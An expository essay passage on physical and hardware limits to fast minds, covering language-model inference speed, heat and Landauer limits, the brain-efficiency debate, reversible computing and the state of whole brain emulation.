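If a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle figure, one chip does as much arithmetic per second as four brains, and all eight billion people together would come to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. In December 2026, Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'* that NVIDIA was shipping over 1,000 racks of these chips a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. At that pace, matching humanity's total would take about 2,300 years, or 23 years if a brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s.

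The table overstates what the hardware can do, because it assumes that memory is not a limit. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. The 2026 data centre has about 12,000 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold one such brain, not 160,000. It could read all the weights 80 times a second, which is less often than a neuron can fire. If each synapse took only one byte, the data centre could hold about 120 brains, or read the weights of a single brain 8,000 times a second.

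Total FLOP/s also don't indicate how fast a single mind would run. An operator with the arithmetic capacity of 160,000 brains could perhaps run 160,000 minds at human speed, but running one mind 160,000 times faster would require every chip to work on the same thought and get its data in time.

### What limits the speed of a language model

Language models show how hard this is in practice. A model can process its whole prompt at once because all the tokens already exist, but it has to write its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes this writing phase as inherently sequential and limited by memory. For each new token, the chip has to fetch all the weights it needs from memory again and multiply with them.

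This gives a simple ceiling. If the memory can deliver B bytes per second (its bandwidth) and the chip must read S bytes per token, then

tokens per second ≤ B / S.

For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, S is 140 gigabytes. The Rubin GPU has a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, so the formula gives 19,200 / 140, or about 137 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies the same formula to older chips and gets 24 tokens per second for an H100 and 57 for its successor, the B200. A flagship phone can run a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, at about 19 tokens per second.

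Faster arithmetic would not raise any of these numbers. The 70-billion-weight model needs about two operations per weight for each token, or 140 billion in total, so generating 137 tokens per second uses less than 0.5% of the Rubin chip's arithmetic capacity. The rest sits idle unless the chip serves other users too. With 100 users, the chip can apply each weight it fetches to 100 different answers, which yields up to 13,700 tokens per second in total, though each user still gets at most 137. This is why the industry finds it much easier to run more copies of a model than to run one copy faster. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has also been growing. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

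Engineers have several ways to raise the ceiling. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two makes it four times higher, or about 549 tokens per second in the Rubin example. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Mixtral, for instance, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion at a time. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. If each guess has an independent 80% chance of being right and the small model guesses four tokens ahead, the large model produces on average

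(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4

tokens per pass, so it reads its weights less than a third as often.

A model also has to reread its stored notes on the text so far, which slows it down. For a 70-billion-weight model of the Llama 3 family with a text of 128,000 tokens, Patel and Singh put these notes at 42.9 gigabytes, which lowers the ceiling from 137 to 105. Chips don't always reach their ceilings, either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user, and found that a cheap L4 GPU achieved about 81% of its peak bandwidth but an H100 only 27%. The H100's memory is rated 11 times faster than the L4's, but it delivered data only 3.7 times faster.

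Spreading one model over many chips speeds it up less than their combined bandwidth suggests. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has a combined bandwidth of 1,400 terabytes per second, enough in theory for 10,000 tokens per second. But if the chips take turns, each handling a few layers, only one is reading from memory at any moment. If they share each layer, they have to exchange results before any can start the next one. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, for short texts, doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the delay between tokens by about 20% or less. Its rule of thumb is that the achievable speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast.

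### How current models compare with people

The fastest systems keep the weights in memory on the processor. Patel and Singh report about 300 tokens per second per user for a 70-billion-weight Llama model running on 576 chips from the company Groq, which fill about nine racks. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites 1,500 tokens per second for a model of the same size on a 2025 system from Cerebras, whose processor takes up a whole silicon wafer. The wafer's bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second would allow 150,000 tokens per second by the formula above, so something other than bandwidth must be the main limit here.

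A token of English is about three-quarters of a word. The human figures below are rough values for a practised adult.

| Activity | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Person typing quickly | 1 |
| Person speaking | 2.5 |
| Person reading silently | 4 |
| Model at 50 tokens per second | 38 |
| Groq, 300 tokens per second | 225 |
| Cerebras, 1,500 tokens per second | 1,125 |

So the fast systems produce text about 90 to 450 times faster than a person speaks, and up to about 1,100 times faster than a person types. Models process prompts even faster than they produce text. One Rubin GPU can do enough arithmetic per second that a 70-billion-weight model would process at most about 29,000 prompt tokens per second, or a 100,000-word book in roughly five seconds. That is not far from Hall's one second per book, though Hall also expected full understanding.

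These figures describe language and may be a poor guide to the speed of thought. People do much of their thinking without putting it into words, and a mathematician may spend an afternoon on something that fits on one line. But many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model needs 100,000 tokens to solve a problem that takes a person ten minutes. At 300 tokens per second, it finishes in five and a half minutes, less than twice as fast as the person, even though it writes 225 times faster than the person can type. A model that needed only 1,000 tokens would finish in about three seconds. The speed-up depends on how much thinking a model does per token, which varies with the model and the problem.

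Speed also trades off against quality. Both fast systems ran models with 70 billion weights, and by the square-root rule a model with a trillion weights, all in use for every token, would be nearly four times slower. In the discussion below *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one commenter suggested that whenever an AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. Chess in 1997 is a counterexample, because an ordinary computer then needed much more time to think than the best human players did in order to match them. The post's author also replied that computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but write text only about 20 times faster (a figure from when 50 tokens per second was typical). If the factor differs that much between tasks, a single number for how fast AI thinks doesn't mean very much.

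The comparison is more informative when an AI has to keep pace with a person. *RUBATO* (2026) calculates how many tokens of private reasoning a model that listens, speaks and thinks at the same time can fit into each 80-millisecond slice of a conversation. It tested budgets from 1 to 32 tokens, a range that covers most current GPUs. A person says about a fifth of a word in 80 milliseconds, while a model at the top of the range could produce about 24 words of private reasoning. *RUBATO*'s worked example is a small model that reads 4.64 billion weights per token, and a larger model would fit fewer tokens into each slice.

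None of the measured speeds is close to a physical limit. The Cerebras system finished one programming task in 1.5 seconds, and *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests that a combination of known methods could plausibly cut this to about 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster. These methods include wiring a model's weights permanently into a chip, running the chip at a higher clock rate and cutting layers out of the model. Some of the speedup, however, would come from designing programming languages that take fewer tokens to write, which would shorten the task without making the model run any faster.

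## What limits do distance, energy and heat set?

*Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* ties each of three physical limits on a fast mind to a constant of nature. The speed of light caps how fast a signal can travel, Boltzmann's constant sets the least heat a computer must give off when it erases information, and Planck's constant caps how many steps it can take per second. Which limit matters most depends on how fast the mind has to run, so it helps to work out what a system organised like a human brain would need to run a thousand or a million times faster.

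### How wide a fast mind can be

A brain is about 15 cm across, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, so a signal can cross it in

0.15 / 120 = 0.00125 seconds,

or 1.25 milliseconds. Suppose that the faster machine keeps the brain's pattern of communication, with distant regions exchanging signals just as often per thought. A machine that thinks a million times faster then has 1.25 nanoseconds for each crossing. Light travels about 37 cm in that time, so the machine can be at most 37 cm wide. At a thousand times faster, it can be 375 metres wide. A machine exactly as wide as a brain could run at most 2.5 million times faster, which is the ratio of the speed of light to 120 metres per second.

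Signals in ordinary wires travel at only about half the speed of light, which would reduce the 37 cm width to about 19 cm. But most of the brain's fibres carry signals much more slowly than 120 metres per second, so the machine might not need to be so small. If the exchanges that matter travel at 10 metres per second in the brain, a machine running a million times faster could be 4.5 metres wide. A design that needed fewer long-distance exchanges could be wider still.

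A machine that is too wide would still work, but its parts would not stay synchronized. A mind running a million times faster than a human would wait 1.25 subjective seconds for a signal to cross a hall 375 metres wide, and at least 18 subjective hours for a message to reach the far side of the Earth.

### Power and heat at the brain's own efficiency

The brain uses about 20 watts. If the faster machine uses the same energy per operation, its power rises in proportion to its speed, so it needs 20 kilowatts to run at 1,000 times the brain's speed and 20 megawatts at 1,000,000 times. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the 20-kilowatt machine costs $2 an hour, and in that hour it produces 1,000 hours of thought at the brain's speed. NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre works out at 2.5 kilowatts each, so eight of them use 20 kilowatts.

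Heat is a bigger problem than the electricity bill, because a faster machine also has to be smaller. A machine that runs ten times faster uses ten times the power and must be a tenth as wide, with a hundredth of the surface area. The heat passing through each square metre therefore rises with the cube of the speed-up, in this case a thousandfold. The table assumes the widest sphere that the speed of light allows.

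| Speed-up | Greatest width | Power | Heat per square metre of surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 375 m | 20 kW | 0.05 W |
| 10,000 | 37 m | 200 kW | 45 W |
| 100,000 | 3.7 m | 2 MW | 45,000 W |
| 1,000,000 | 37 cm | 20 MW | 45 million W |
| 10,000,000 | 3.7 cm | 200 MW | 45 billion W |

The Sun's surface gives off about 63 million watts per square metre, and the million-fold machine gives off close to that much per square metre. An H100 GPU gives off roughly 860,000 watts per square metre of chip, a level the sphere reaches at a speed-up of about 270,000.

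The comparison with the Sun applies only to a machine that loses all its heat through its outer surface, but engineers cool chips by running something colder past them. Water that warms by 50°C would have to flow through the sphere at about 96 litres per second to carry off 20 megawatts. The sphere has a volume of only 27 litres and would produce about seven times as much heat per litre as the core of a typical nuclear power reactor. Such a machine would be very difficult to build, but no law of physics forbids it.

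The assumption that energy per operation stays constant matters more. It is optimistic for a given type of chip, because transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, which uses more energy. But it could be pessimistic about hardware in general, if some hardware can compute with much less energy than a brain.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost. At a temperature T, measured from absolute zero, each erased bit releases at least

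kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature (300 K), this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so either starting value gives the same result. At the smallest scale, the laws of physics never merge two states into one. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the difference between the two starting states therefore has to survive somewhere. If the computer no longer holds it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. According to *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012), physicists first measured this heat in 2012, when they used a laser to trap a tiny bead between two positions and tracked it as it flipped from one to the other.

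Computers erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, it erases the information about which of the other three input pairs it received, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out. A NOT gate erases nothing, because its input can be worked out from its output, so Landauer's limit does not apply to it. The limit is lower at lower temperatures, but refrigerating a computer on a warm planet saves no energy overall, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder computer saves.

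### How far chips and brains are from the limit

In chips of the early 2020s, switching a logic gate took between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum. Much of this gap will remain as long as people build chips the way they do now. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the standard chip technology. They started with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a typical operation. Each switch needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules to resist random thermal noise. They then allowed for control circuits, current that leaks through idle transistors, and the energy needed to charge the wires whenever a signal changes. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule,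 about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

The Rubin chips of 2026 have hardly narrowed the gap. Ho and colleagues use a rough rule that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much work as a 4-bit one. If so, a Rubin data centre performs the equivalent of 2.6 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, including the energy used for cooling and networking. That is still only about 1/180 of the CMOS limit.

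The brain's place on this scale depends on how much computing it does. Carlsmith's main range for this was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Landauer's minimum in the table assumes that each 4-bit operation erases both inputs, a total of 8 bits.

| Hardware | 4-bit operations per joule | Times more energy than Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, if it does 10¹³ per second | 5 × 10¹¹ | 87 million |
| Rubin data centre, 2026 | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 1.7 million |
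| Brain, if it does 10¹⁵ per second | 5 × 10¹³ | 870,000 |
| Best possible CMOS chip | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 9,300 |
| Brain, if it does 10¹⁷ per second | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 8,700 |

On Carlsmith's middle estimate of how much computing the brain does, the brain is about twice as efficient as a 2026 data centre, and chips could eventually become about 90 times more efficient than the brain. If the brain does a hundred times more computing than that estimate, it is already about as efficient as a CMOS chip can ever be.

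The table includes only the energy used for arithmetic, but moving data often takes more. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses over 500 times as much energy as multiplying it. The brain avoids this transfer by storing each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it.

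### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Yudkowsky has argued that the brain's computation is "something like half a million times less efficient" than thermodynamics allows. He reasoned that a neuron pumps thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre to prepare for its next spike. Jacob Cannell, who quotes this passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, had already argued in *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the best efficiency its kind of hardware can reach. If so, an AI that redesigned its own chips would soon run out of improvements.

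Cannell argues that a bit needs about 1 electronvolt of energy to survive thermal noise, roughly 50 times Landauer's minimum, because at 0.1 electronvolts it would be wrong 1% of the time. A synapse works with continuous quantities, and he estimates that multiplying those to 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and sending a bit along it takes the energy of a bit again at every tile. He concluded that the brain's wiring and its synapses each need between 0.1 and 1 watt, out of the roughly 10 watts he thinks the brain uses.

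Critics disputed all three. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous physics writer DaemonicSigil, replied that a bit may need a lot of energy to be reliable, but a computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only kT ln 2 has to turn into heat. Computers also don't have to multiply with continuous quantities, and a digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using 0.32 electronvolts instead of the 6,000 or so that Cannell's method implies. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

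The physicist Steven Byrnes, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explained why real wires waste so much energy. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a bit along a wire. Because the energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, sending the signal at the transistor's voltage uses about half a million times more energy than necessary. Engineers could avoid this with a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or with a different kind of switch. Byrnes thinks several such designs are sound in principle, but he doesn't expect any in commercial chips soon.

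Another critic, spxtr, found a counterexample to Cannell's estimate that moving a bit one millimetre takes at least around 10 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). A 100-metre coaxial cable listed in an electronics catalogue loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than Cannell's minimum by a factor of more than 150. The cable is too big to fit inside a chip, but it shows that the laws of physics don't set the minimum Cannell proposed.

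Cannell answered that he had only ever meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit they erase, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, had offered a prize for the best contributions to the debate. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he wrote that he had become much more sceptical and that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

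The critics seem to be right about the laws of physics. Cannell's narrower claim about conventional hardware could still be true, but only if the brain does around 10¹⁷ operations per second. Ege Erdil, one of the four prize-winners, also co-wrote the CMOS estimate that this comparison rests on. The dispute has limited bearing on speed, because even if no machine could beat the brain's efficiency, one that matched it would need only 20 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster.

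Cannell also offers a plausible reason why brains are slow. A fixed amount of power can run a large memory that is read slowly or a small memory that is read quickly. An animal whose brain runs on about 20 watts and must remember decades of experience does better with the large, slow memory. A machine supplied by a power station can have a large memory and read it quickly.

### What reversible computing could change

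Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and no information is erased. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps can carry out any computation.

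To save this energy in practice, the circuit must also change its voltages gradually, which takes time. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that running a reversible chip at half the speed cuts its energy use to a quarter. The chip then does half as many operations per second, and each one takes half as much energy. Two such chips match the original chip's output using half the power. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), chips that run slowly enough might need so little cooling that engineers could pack them closer together.

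Doubling a reversible chip's speed doubles the energy of each operation, so spreading AI work across many slower chips saves energy. Reversible hardware would therefore be better for running many minds on less energy than for making a single mind think much faster.

Reversible computing is at an early stage. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. In April 2026 Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, described the company's chips as proofs of concept, not commercial products. But Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* reports that researchers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, expect conventional efficiency gains to slow soon and regard reversible computing as the way to keep improving.

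### The ultimate limits

Quantum mechanics sets a limit that even a perfectly reversible computer cannot avoid. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. It can therefore perform at most

2E / πħ

operations per second. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass went into computing, E would equal mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, at a quarter of this rate, but critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's figure a thousand-fold for parallel work and a billion-fold for serial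 work.

Nobody is likely to build the ultimate laptop. Its memory would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one in ten billion operations went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the Sun's total output. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second, still 10²⁵ times Carlsmith's middle figure for a brain.

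Distance would limit the speed of a brain-like mind long before these limits did. The ultimate laptop is about 10 cm wide, and light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross it. If the laptop had to keep the brain's pattern of communication, its thinking would be less than four million times faster than a human's, even though it would perform more than 10³⁵ times as many operations. Lloyd notes that a computer gets better at serial work as it shrinks, and that only a black hole would be entirely serial.

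### Which speed-ups physics permits

A thousand-fold speed-up is well within the limits, even with the hardware of 2026. On Carlsmith's middle figure, 250 Rubin GPUs could do the arithmetic, but memory bandwidth would require more. If the machine must fetch one byte for each of 10¹⁴ signals a second, a thousand-fold speed-up needs 10¹⁷ bytes per second, which is the full bandwidth of about 5,200 GPUs. They would use 13 megawatts and fill 72 racks, which fit easily into a hall 50 metres wide. Light crosses that hall in 0.17 of the 1.25 microseconds available, leaving about a microsecond for the network equipment to pass each signal on.

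At speedups of 10,000 to 100,000 times, the machine would need parts about as efficient as the brain's, with memory and arithmetic in the same place. Such hardware would use at most 2 megawatts in a sphere up to 3.7 metres wide, and ordinary liquid cooling could remove the heat.

A million-fold speed-up needs hardware more energy-efficient than the brain, or cooling beyond that of a nuclear reactor. With GPUs, the memory traffic alone would require over five million chips and 13 gigawatts, and the chips would not fit into a 37 cm sphere. But if 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough for a brain at normal speed, the best possible CMOS chips could do the sped-up arithmetic with about 210 kilowatts. The sphere would then give off less heat per square metre than an H100. Its circuits would also have to be fast, because the 5 milliseconds between a neuron's fastest spikes would shrink to 5 nanoseconds,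 or ten cycles of a 2 GHz clock.

At a ten-million-fold speed-up, a machine made of even ideal CMOS chips would be a ball 3.7 cm wide, giving off nearly eight times as much heat per square metre as the Sun's surface. A billion-fold speed-up is out of reach for any computer that erases bits as it works. The machine would have to be less than half a millimetre wide, and even at Landauer's minimum it would produce 23 kilowatts of heat, about 800 times as much per square metre as the Sun's surface. Only a mind that used far fewer long-distance signals than a brain, or erased almost nothing, could run that fast.

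## Could a brain be copied into a computer and sped up?

Whole brain emulation is the most direct version of the speed route. Researchers would scan a particular brain in great detail, build a software model of it and run the model on a computer. The model should behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. A copy of a capable scientist would also be a capable scientist, and a fast enough computer would make it a weak superintelligence.

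Copying a brain into a computer would not require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation* that a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours would be enough. The copy should then think, even if nobody understands how. They conceded that, in practice, researchers would need some understanding of brain function to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

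An emulation has to produce a particular person's behaviour through the same internal causes, whereas a simulation only has to match the behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

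### The steps and what each one lacks

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals after death. They would have to handle much larger pieces than laboratories normally do, with far less damage.
2. Scan it. A machine cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, images of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes.
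3. Reconstruct the wiring. AI traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae, but at $100 each, 100 billion human neurons would cost $10 trillion.
4. Fit a model of each cell and synapse. This takes recordings from living brains, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest are zebrafish larvae, at about 80%, and the worm *C. elegans*, at about 50%. Most such recordings are too slow to catch individual spikes.
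5. Run the model. A mouse brain made of simple model neurons needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one GPU can supply, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what one GPU has.
6. Check its behaviour. The field has no agreed test of whether an emulation is faithful.

The cost of the third step is falling quickly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. By 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that better AI had cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, imaging and proofreading it would cost about half a billion dollars.

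### How much detail a copy would need

Sandberg and Bostrom listed 11 levels of detail at which a program could model a human brain. Each level from 5 to 10 includes everything in the previous level.

| Level | What the model includes | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What each mental module does | unknown | unknown | none |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | 0.00003 | unknown | none |
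| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063 |
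| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | unknown | unknown | none |

Most people at the 2007 workshop behind the report thought that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. This assumes that details below some level do not matter, just as a computer's logic does not depend on the path of each electron. If there is no such level, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

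The forecast years come from the report's more optimistic projection. The report labels them as the dates when $1 million would buy enough processing power, but its entry for 2008 is a supercomputer that cost about $100 million, so they make more sense as forecasts for the world's fastest computer. On that reading, the forecast for level 4 was only three years early, since no supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark until 2022. The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier can do about 160 times as much arithmetic per second as level 4 requires, but only about a sixtieth of what level 5 requires.

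Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and the cost of scanning to hold the field back, but computing power turned out to be less of a problem than data. In 2005 Izhikevich had already simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Each second of activity took 50 days to simulate, and the network's wiring was not copied from anyone's brain.

### What researchers have copied so far

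| Tissue mapped | Neurons | Synaptic connections |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 302 | thousands |
| Female fruit fly, brain (2024) | 139,255 | over 50 million |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,691 | about 100 million |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex (2025) | about 120,000 | 523 million |

The map of a male fly's brain is the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Researchers cut the fly's nervous system into 66 pieces and imaged them with seven electron microscopes running for a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the reconstruction took 44 years of human labour. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take 26 million years of labour, so mapping one depends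 on AI doing nearly all of the proofreading.

Two models show how much researchers can learn from a fly's wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues represented every neuron in the female fly's brain as a simple unit that adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires if the total passes a threshold. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, this model could predict which neurons respond to a taste or a touch, and identified pathways for feeding and grooming. Another group gave an artificial neural network the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. Its units' activity matched recordings from living flies across dozens of experiments.

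In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded a fruit fly", with a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself, and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the program fed sensations from the body into the brain model and read the output of a few of the over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain. The commands switched on ready-made controllers for walking or grooming, and the company had chosen some of the links by hand.

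*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that these controllers could already produce the movements in the video. The video would have looked much the same if a short script had told the body to groom if dusty, feed if it touched sugar and otherwise walk.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning had happened in the added network, so a randomly wired "brain" should have worked equally well. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was fair to say the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

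A better test is whether the neurons inside a model behave like real ones. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* on a model that researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented in November 2026. They linked a map of the fly's nerve cord to 96 leg muscles and thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the digital fly to turn, a group of neurons descending from the brain showed activity like that seen in live flies making similar movements. Activating these neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn. This is much better evidence than a lifelike video, although it covers only one kind of movement.

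A fly-sized model is easy to run by comparison. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's project page, describes all of the male fly's neurons running on a consumer graphics card at 1.46 times the speed of a live fly. So someone has already sped up a fly's nervous system in a limited sense, but with neurons as simplified as Shiu's. Many similar projects had virtual flies play video games. Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the projects he could check lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

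Work on mammals is much further behind. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is about 0.2% of a mouse brain. A similar piece of human cortex is less than a millionth of a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A Stanford project announced in November 2026 plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away".

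### Why a wiring diagram is not an emulation

Researchers first mapped the worm's wiring in 1986, but 40 years later nobody has faithfully emulated its 302 neurons. Models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours. But a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and gives only a rough idea of how strongly. Electron microscopes reveal little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors pick them up, and a neuron's response depends on both.

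Recording the neurons' activity helps, but several explanations often fit the same recordings. Suppose that neurons A and C both connect to neuron B and always fire together, producing a response of 10 units in B. A might contribute 9 units and C 1, or A might contribute 2 and C 8. Recordings can't distinguish these cases unless A or C fires alone. Silencing C would show which is true, because B's response would fall to 9 in the first case and to 2 in the second. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want systematic experiments of this kind, starting with small animals, so that others can learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

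The brain's chemistry also changes how the same wiring behaves. A fly responds differently to sugar when it is hungry than when it is well fed. Hundreds of signalling chemicals contribute to such changes, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of these chemicals.

In the discussion below *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one commenter doubted that an emulation needs all this detail, because artificial networks keep working when engineers delete connections or round off the weights, and brains evolved to cope with noise. Another replied that rounding errors are mostly independent, while a missing chemical affects the whole model. If a neuron has 5,000 equally strong synapses, independent errors of 1% in each produce an error of only about 0.014% in their total, but a 1% error that they all share stays at 1%. Rough measurements of individual synapses may therefore be good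 enough, but an emulation that leaves out an important chemical could go badly wrong.

Learning matters most for the speed route. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience, and Eon Systems acknowledges that its fly has almost none of this. A sped-up scientist who could form no new memories would gain very little from a thousand subjective years. The copy would not have to preserve anyone's personality, though. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of one individual from a "species generic" one, which has the full range of human behaviour and learning ability but doesn't resemble a particular person. A generic emulation would be enough for a weak superintelligence if someone educated it.

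### Hanson's society of fast minds

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the fullest account of what might happen if emulation worked before anyone had built a smarter kind of mind. Hanson supposes that a typical "em", or emulated person, would run about 1,000 times faster than a human, and that most ems would be copies of perhaps a thousand or fewer unusually productive people.

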